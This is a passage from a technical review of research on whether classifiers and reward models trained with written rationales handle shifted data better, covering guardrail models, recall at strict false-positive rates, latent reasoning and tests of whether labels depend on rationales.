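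Na acknowledges the gap and tries to address it with two measurements. Generating the reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state estimated the probability of harm at about 0.67 both early and late in the reasoning. Na concludes that the model usually reaches a verdict before generating the reasoning to justify it.

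The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may reach the same verdict each time and still need the reasoning, just as a person who repeats a long multiplication usually gets the same product but may still need the working. A more direct test would compare the verdict after reasoning with the verdict the same model gives immediately. Also, 5% of inputs is a lot in this context, because if every changed verdict were a correction, accuracy would rise by 5 points, far more than the differences between most of these classifiers.

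*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) made the more direct comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model not fine-tuned for the task. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it classified 705 of them correctly but wrongly flagged 63 others that it had previously got right. Reasoning can therefore correct many errors in a model that hasn't learned the task, but there may be fewer left to correct after fine-tuning. Na found that a single number computed from the encoder's internal state separated harmful from harmless inputs with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, which suggests that most decisions in these tests need few intermediate steps. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that combine several conditions.

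### Recall when false alarms must be rare

A busy chatbot may receive millions of harmless messages, so even a small false-positive rate would block many legitimate users. Chegini and colleagues therefore measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner's data and tested it both when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and when it gave the verdict immediately.

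Accuracy at the default threshold was higher with reasoning than without (80.6% versus 76.9%), but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was much lower (13.8% versus 40.0%). The gap narrowed as the permitted false-positive rate rose. At 5%, recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

The researchers attribute the drop to polarised confidence. As the model reasons, its reasoning settles on one answer, and its final probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the evidence is weak. In one example, a user asked an unmodified Llama model for the script of a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% after the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams.

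Recall at a fixed false-positive rate falls because harmless texts that the model's rationale led it to flag get scores as high as those of plainly harmful ones. High confidence alone doesn't reduce recall, because if every score moved toward 0 or 1 but the texts stayed in the same order, a new threshold would give the same result.

At the default threshold, the model with reasoning flagged 76.9% of harmful texts and 15.3% of harmless ones. If its scores had ranked the flagged texts at random, reducing false positives to 1% would have meant keeping only about one flagged text in 15, and recall would have fallen to 76.9/15.3, or about 5%. The measured recall at that false positive rate was 13.8%, so the scores carried some useful information, but much less than the direct scores did.

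Four of the nine test sets came from sources outside the training data. The table gives the unweighted average of the individual results for these four and for the other five.

| Test sets | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from training sources | 84.6% | 80.7% | 17.6% | 45.7% |
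| Four from other sources | 75.4% | 77.9% | 5.2% | 38.6% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on all five familiar sets but lowered it on three of the four others. The exception was OpenAI's moderation test, where accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. Even there, the model ranked the texts better without reasoning (a ROC-AUC of 0.950 versus 0.921), so its low accuracy in that mode came largely from a badly placed threshold. The other three sets provide no evidence that reasoning makes this model more robust to new text.

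All the fine-tuning examples contained reasoning, and the direct mode is the same model with its reasoning suppressed. The comparison therefore measures the effect of writing reasoning at test time, not the effect of training on it. Na's results for an encoder trained only on labels point the same way. At a 1% false-positive rate, the encoder's recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning classifier, though the two models also differ in design.

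The pattern also held for most models that Chegini and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, and for the related task of detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. In the 2026 version of *Reasoning's Razor*, they tested whether the capitalisation of the labels mattered. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model had a recall of 50% to 54% when it answered directly and 37% to 41% with reasoning, depending on the capitalisation.

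Reasoning can still give higher recall at a strict threshold when its default false-positive rate is very low. On a set of questions about COVID-19, one reasoning model had a default false-positive rate of only 2.4%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without, and 79.2% when the scores from the two modes were averaged. Over all six sets of questions in that task, the averaged scores had a recall of 58.0%, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Averaging also kept the accuracy advantage of reasoning, but the developer has to pay for the reasoning on every input.

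### Reasoning compressed into internal states

Some classifiers from 2026 learn from written reasoning but don't write it at test time. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's data. The model first learns to write the reasoning in full. Training then replaces the first written step with an internal step, in which the model feeds numbers from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The researchers blend these numbers with a representation of the most likely next words, which makes training more stable. Later stages replace further steps, until the model takes six internal steps and then gives its verdict.

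Unlike GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard does not write out its reasoning, and this did not lower its F1 on unfamiliar sources. With 8 billion parameters each, CoLaGuard had an average F1 of 83.78% over ten tests and GuardReasoner had 83.77%. On the five tests from sources outside the training data, the averages were 83.2% for CoLaGuard and 82.7% for GuardReasoner. CoLaGuard took 0.34 seconds per input, compared with 4.4 seconds for GuardReasoner.

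*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tested transfer more thoroughly. The work started from ARBITER, a classifier that writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, the strongest case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. The paper's classifier, LR-Guard, replaces this text with 32 learned tokens that it processes in one pass. It is trained to make its internal states at these tokens resemble ARBITER's states during reasoning. A separate add-on can turn these states back into readable text if someone asks for an explanation.

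The researchers trained each model on one dataset and tested it on two others. The table gives F1 for unsafe prompts on those two datasets. LEG is a smaller classifier that learns to predict the label and pick out the unsafe words, but it doesn't reason.

| Trained on → tested on | ARBITER, written reasoning | LR-Guard, internal reasoning | LEG, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 → WildGuardMix | 84.2% | 82.9% | 79.0% |
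| Aegis 2.0 → ToxicChat | 71.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| WildGuardMix → Aegis 2.0 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 68.0% | 69.3% | 61.7% |
| ToxicChat → Aegis 2.0 | 78.9% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 73.4% | 73.8% | 67.5% |

ARBITER averages 76.4%, LR-Guard 76.3% and LEG 73.0%. ARBITER's lead over LEG was 3.4 points on unseen datasets and 1.6 points on in-distribution data. The lead would be larger on unseen datasets if reasoning helped with transfer, but the larger size of the reasoning models could produce the same pattern.

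Label-only classifiers closer in size to ARBITER and LR-Guard do better than LEG. One, also a Llama 3.1 model trained on Aegis 2.0, scored 82.1% on WildGuardMix, 2.1 points below ARBITER and 0.8 points below LR-Guard. Another, with 7 billion parameters and trained on WildGuardMix, scored 81.9% on Aegis 2.0, level with ARBITER. Different teams trained these models with different settings, so differences this small are weak evidence about the effect of rationales.

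LR-Guard also did well on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" is a false cue. It flagged 4.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 4.8% for ARBITER, so internal reasoning worked about as well as written reasoning on these questions.

Both studies show that a classifier can keep its performance without writing out its reasoning, but neither trained a label-only version of its own classifier under matching conditions to test whether it needed reasoning at all. Sai and colleagues found that skipping all six internal steps lowered CoLaGuard's F1 from 83.78% to 80.92%. However, the model had learned to give its verdict after those steps, so removing them would probably hurt even if a label-only model could learn to do equally well without them. The main results of both studies also leave open whether internal reasoning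 polarises confidence, because they don't include recall at a fixed low false-positive rate.

### Do new rules explain the disagreement?

These findings would be consistent with each other if reasoning helped under new rules and made no difference under familiar ones. The table shows how much reasoning changed F1 in comparisons where both versions used the same base model and training data.

| Comparison | Change on standard tests | Change on new policies |
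|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues, Llama 8B | +0.9 points | +3.3 points |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, Gemma 4B | +2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Na, Llama 1.24B | −0.1 points | not tested |
| Na, T5 220M | −7.1 points | not tested |

Only the first row supports the explanation. In the second, reasoning helped more under the standard rules than under new ones. Na's results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, because none of the models had to follow a new policy. The results better fit a narrower explanation, that reasoning helps when a new policy contradicts the old one. This would account for the contrast between CoSA and DynaGuard, and reasoning raised CoSA scores for both of Sreedhar and colleagues' models. But the gain on Gemma was under 2 points, so most of the support comes from one model on one test collection.

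Rationales can also help when the moderation policy stays the same but the kind of text changes. Alderete and colleagues found that adding a one-sentence reason after the label raised accuracy on adversarially written prompts by 11 points or more.

Sreedhar and colleagues also used larger models than Na and made five passes through the data instead of one, and both differences should favour reasoning. They measured F1 at the default threshold. Chegini and colleagues also found an advantage for reasoning there, but it vanished under a strict limit on false alarms. A new policy changes how much of the text counts as harmful, so it can easily leave a label-only classifier with a badly placed threshold. Some of the gain on CoSA could come from a misplaced threshold, and recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show how much.

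A decisive experiment would train label-only and reasoning versions of one model on many different policies, then test both on policies that contradict the ones in training, alongside a label-only model retrained on the new policies. Na argues that label-only classifiers take less work to update by retraining, because a reasoning classifier needs new rationales as well as new labels whenever the rules change. But retraining takes time, and until a team has labelled enough examples under the new rules, its classifier can use only the policy's text to apply them.

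## When the written rationale fails or does not decide the label

A rationale can make a classifier more robust only if, on the shifted data, it points to the right label and the label depends on it. Suppose a share q of the rationales point to the right label, and the model's direct judgement is right with probability p. In a share d of cases the model bases its label on the rationale, and otherwise on its direct judgement. If d is the same for good and bad rationales, writing them changes accuracy by

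d × (q − p)

In the earlier example, 66% of rationales and 55% of direct judgements were right on shifted data. A model that always followed its rationale would gain 11 points, but one that followed it only a fifth of the time would gain about 2.

### Written steps on unfamiliar puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning stays correct on shifted data. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data, which consisted of letter puzzles with two operations. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" puts the first letter at the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle lists the operations in order, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

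On combinations of operations from the training data, the models got every puzzle entirely right. The table shows their results on new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move–move | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace–replace | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move only | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
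| Move–replace only | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training puzzle that began with "move" continued with "replace". A model could therefore solve all of these puzzles without using the second instruction, which is a shortcut within the reasoning itself. At test time it would get the first step right and the second wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that the models did fall back on the most similar combination from training.

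In the last two rows, the order of the two operations doesn't affect the answer, and APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. The models wrote the steps in the only order they had learned, which gave the wrong intermediate string but the right answer. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of pattern matching. But the answer follows from the written step, so the models correctly solved a different puzzle rather than ignoring their own reasoning.

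Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on puzzles with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting, deleting or changing symbols in the question lowered accuracy too, although deleting a letter from the string arguably creates a different puzzle.

Models that failed on new combinations learned them quickly after further training on data in which about 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind. As with the username cue, a few counterexamples can rule out a shortcut that no amount of the original data would rule out.

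Zhao and colleagues also prove that test loss is at most

training loss + 2B × distance + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible loss and the distance between the training and test distributions runs from 0 to 1. This can't explain the failures. If a combination never appears in training, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss. The theorem is then compatible with anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

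### Whether the result extends to large pretrained models

In a blog post responding to the first version of the paper, Sean Goedecke doubted that results from a model with 600,000 parameters would carry over to models with billions. Goedecke argued that such a small model might be able to apply operations in sequence but not break a combination down into its parts. Goedecke also objected that the paper calls the reasoning a "mirage" without comparing it to how people reason.

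A later version of the paper partly answers the first objection. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the puzzles. Accuracy fell in similar ways under all three kinds of shift. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent the problem when the fine-tuning data are this narrow, but the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that pretraining covers well.

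More varied training data gave a much better result. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar puzzles with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. They trained versions with and without written steps and tested them on longer puzzles. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with written steps, then without them.

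| Puzzles in training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% / 10.9% | 63.1% / 7.0% | 36.3% / 2.7% | 22.3% / 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% / 75.9% | 95.7% / 30.2% | 88.9% / 11.0% | 79.3% / 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% / 51.0% | 97.9% / 26.6% | 94.0% / 12.2% | 90.4% / 5.7% |

They also left one operation out of all the multi-step training puzzles, so the model saw it only in one-step puzzles. On five-step tests, accuracy was between 85% and 97% with written steps, depending on the operation, and between 17% and 36% without them.

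The format of the steps helps explain this. At each step, the model wrote out the current sequence and the remaining operations, so the next step looked like the start of a shorter puzzle. Without this information, average accuracy on seven-step puzzles in the left-out-operation tests fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

The paper's theory leads to the same conclusion. A chain of steps can give a wrong answer only if at least one step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With nine steps that each fail 1% of the time, at most 9% of answers are wrong. This bound also holds for new combinations of steps, as long as each step is familiar. If the steps aren't familiar, the bound gets an extra term for each one, equal to the largest difference in error between its training and test versions that any model of the given type could show.

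Neither study involved classifying ordinary text, but together they suggest under which shifts a rationale might still help. Written steps could help when a new moderation policy combines familiar questions in a new way, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is a quotation. Unfamiliar slang makes the individual steps harder, and the model may then write a bad rationale or fall back on a default, as Huang and colleagues suspected their code models did.

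### Testing whether the label depends on the rationale

Even a correct rationale doesn't help if the model doesn't use it to choose the label. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that answers "Yes" to every question about prime numbers, even after writing that the two smallest primes are 6 and 5. Researchers can't tell whether a model used its rationale just by reading it. They have to change the rationale, let the model finish with a label, and check whether the label changes.

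For the post about sports announcers, the model might write "This post implies that women are not competent." There are three basic tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result if the label depends on the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replace it with "This post does not imply anything offensive" | The label changes to "Not offensive" |
| Remove | Delete it, or cut it off early, and ask for the label | The label changes on posts where the model needed the rationale |
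| Resample | Have the model write several new rationales | When the rationales disagree, the labels disagree in the same way |

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which final answers often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed intermediate steps.

Only rationale-first models need these tests, and each test can mislead. An edit can make the text so odd that the model reacts to the oddness, so researchers should also check that a paraphrase with the same meaning leaves the label unchanged. Removing the rationale gives the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on, and it may fail for that reason alone. Resampling is informative only if the new rationales reach different conclusions, which limits what Na's test of a content-safety model can show.

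A model can pass the edit test and still rely on a shortcut. For example, it might use a username to choose the rationale's stock opening. Changing the opening would then change the label every time, so the label would appear to depend entirely on the rationale. To find the shortcut, a researcher would also have to remove the username from the post and check whether the rationale changes.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tried a test that changes the input instead. Their models judged whether an image would persuade people to follow a message such as "Make coffee at home". Untrained models often took a shortcut and called an image persuasive just because it showed something related to the message, such as a coffee machine. The researchers had one AI model turn each rationale into instructions for weakening the evidence it cited, and another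 edit the image accordingly. They then calculated

change = log p(original label | original image) − log p(original label | edited image)

A positive value means the classifier became less confident, and the researchers counted any positive value as a pass. Human raters judged that about 75% of the edits had the intended effect on persuasiveness.

The researchers also checked whether the image supported the rationale and whether the rationale supported the label. Averaged over four models, fine-tuning on rationales raised the share of rationales that the image supported from 61.5% to 79.3%, and the share that supported the label by about 9 percentage points. But the fine-tuned models passed the image-editing test less often than models without fine-tuning. Their rationales described the image more accurately, but the details they cited affected the label less. The researchers suggest that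 training on rationales written to cover many details taught the models to mention minor ones. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model used its rationale, because a classifier could respond to the coffee machine directly and mention it separately.

### Right verdicts for generic reasons

A model's reasons can get worse while its verdicts stay just as accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using reward models that list their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. They took preferences that human experts had explained in writing and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Another model then counted how many of the experts' points appeared among the reward model's reasons. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't count for several.

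In one example, the user asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the experts' four points, but o3-mini gave none and instead praised the emoji and the heading, which described the adverts as "Under 100 Characters".

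The researchers then trained two Qwen models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. One version of each earned a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The other earned

reward = verdict reward × reason score

The reason score is higher when the model lists more of the experts' points and lists them earlier. If the experts made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. If the model's verdict is wrong, the score is zero regardless of its reasons.

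During training, the two versions chose the right answer almost equally often, but their reasons diverged. The table shows the share of the experts' points that the models found.

| Test data | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing, different annotators | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

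When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the models cited less specific evidence and made more general claims, such as that one answer was "more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. That share fell to almost zero when the researchers also rewarded good reasons.

Rewarding reasons also helped on benchmarks outside the training data. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for the smaller model and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the larger one. On JudgeBench, which has harder knowledge and reasoning questions, it rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. A chat model trained with the larger reward model scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone.

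So two models with nearly the same accuracy in training can differ a good deal on new data, and the one with better reasons did better. This doesn't show that its verdicts depended on its reasons, because the experts' points also gave the second version far more information about what makes an answer good, which could have improved its verdicts directly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A model can evidently produce reasons that experts would recognise without basing its verdict on them.

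### Label-only training of a model that can already reason

Many recent models write their reasoning in a separate block before they answer. Fine-tuning such a model on answers without that block can make it stop writing one. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training answers included a short explanation but no reasoning block, so the models weren't trained strictly on labels alone. Training on bare labels would presumably be at least as likely to suppress the reasoning.

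On new chemistry questions, two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing usable reasoning altogether, while their accuracy kept improving and reached 50% to 57%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought that the training was going well. The damage showed on shifted data. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote complete reasoning for only 60% of the questions when trained in its default format, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It got 98% of the questions right when it did reason, which implies about 53% when it didn't. The model could still reason well but did so less often. (Some of the gap may arise because it skipped the reasoning on harder questions.)

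When training examples lack reasoning, their format matters a great deal. Some formats omit the reasoning block, while others include an empty one. An empty block adds tokens to the loss, and the model can reduce that loss by learning to leave the block empty. As a remedy, Twist and colleagues tested loss masking, which keeps the empty block in the training text but excludes its tokens from the loss. The model still learns the answers but is not trained to skip the reasoning. A second version also excludes the question from the loss. For comparison, the researchers filled the blocks with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini.

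Masking preserved nearly all of the reasoning on maths and code for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and much more of it on chemistry than ordinary fine-tuning did. Qwen3-8B may have learned less chemistry with masking, since its accuracy peaked at 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when it trained on GPT-5-mini's reasoning. The results were less favourable to masking for the other two models. The table shows how often the models wrote complete reasoning after training.

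| Treatment of the missing reasoning | Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|
| No block (the default) | 0% | 45% |
| Empty block | 71% | 80% |
| Empty block, masked | 62% | 69% |
| Empty block and question, masked | 54% | 53% |
| Reasoning written by GPT-5-mini | nearly 100% | 22% |

Both forms of masking beat the default, but for these models an ordinary empty block did even better. Reasoning from a stronger model worked best for Llama and worst for Olmo, which often stopped before finishing its reasoning. No single format was safe for all four models, so developers need to count how often a model still reasons after fine-tuning.

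In the image-persuasion study, Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned four models on labels without rationales, then asked them to write a rationale before the label. Balanced accuracy was 5.5 to 9.4 points lower than when the models answered directly. LLaVA failed to write the rationale in 86% of cases, and Gemma's label matched its rationale only 81% of the time. Qwen labeled 68% of the images persuasive, although only about half were.

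After label-only training, however, the models could still judge images when asked for a rationale. Before fine-tuning, asking for a rationale had already lowered accuracy on three of the four models, and their balanced accuracy with rationales was between 52% and 62%. Even after the largest drop, every label-only model would score higher than it did at the start. Training had improved the models' direct judgements, and only part of that improvement carried over when they wrote a rationale.

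Models fine-tuned on rationales could generate explanations for their labels without losing accuracy. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% for label-only models answering directly. Rationales brought little or no gain on three of the four models. The shift was mild, in that the test messages were new to the models.

In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern for tabular data, such as loan applications. They argue that a model trained only on labels learns to give short answers and no longer reliably explains them. But their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare different kinds of rationale training with untrained models and don't include a model trained only on labels.

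### Why a plausible rationale is weak evidence

Liang, Tan and colleagues show how good a rationale can look when the prediction is poor. Their models read a loan application and wrote a rationale, then predicted whether the applicant would default. To check the rationales, the researchers removed the prediction and asked GPT-5.5 to infer it from the rest of the text. GPT-5.5 inferred it correctly for all 100 applications sampled from each of three models. Only 2 of about 18,300 numbers cited in the rationales were wrong. Human raters gave one model's rationales 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.3 for being useful in making a decision.

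Yet the models' F1 for defaults was only 25% to 26%, or about six errors for every default they correctly predicted. Predicting that everyone will default would score about 15%, since roughly 8% of applicants do, and the best conventional method scored 29.8%. The task is hard because almost identical applications can have different outcomes. The figures in a rationale can therefore all be correct and fully support the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

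How much a plausible rationale should raise confidence depends on how often wrong predictions come with one:

odds(right | plausible) = odds(right) × P(plausible | right) / P(plausible | wrong)

Suppose a classifier labels 60% of posts from a new forum correctly, and a reader finds the rationale plausible for 95% of its correct labels and 90% of its wrong ones. A plausible rationale then raises the probability that the label is correct from 60% to only 61%. If 30% of the wrong labels came with a plausible rationale instead, the probability would rise to 83%.

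Common ways of training on rationales push this ratio toward 1. A model that writes training rationales from the correct label can write a persuasive case for almost any label, and the classifier learns to do the same for whichever label it predicts. On shifted data, more of the predictions are wrong, but nothing in the training makes the rationales for them less fluent. Readers may also miss more mistakes, because unfamiliar slang can mislead both them and the classifier.

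Specific claims, such as "the first advert is over 100 characters", are more useful than general plausibility because a reader can check them. A claim like "the second answer is more engaging" could support almost any verdict. But checking claims may not be enough, since the loan rationales were full of correct figures. Before relying on rationales from a new source, a developer could label a small sample of its posts and have people rate the rationales without seeing the correct labels. If the rationales for wrong predictions are rated as highly as those for right ones, they don't help people decide which predictions to trust.
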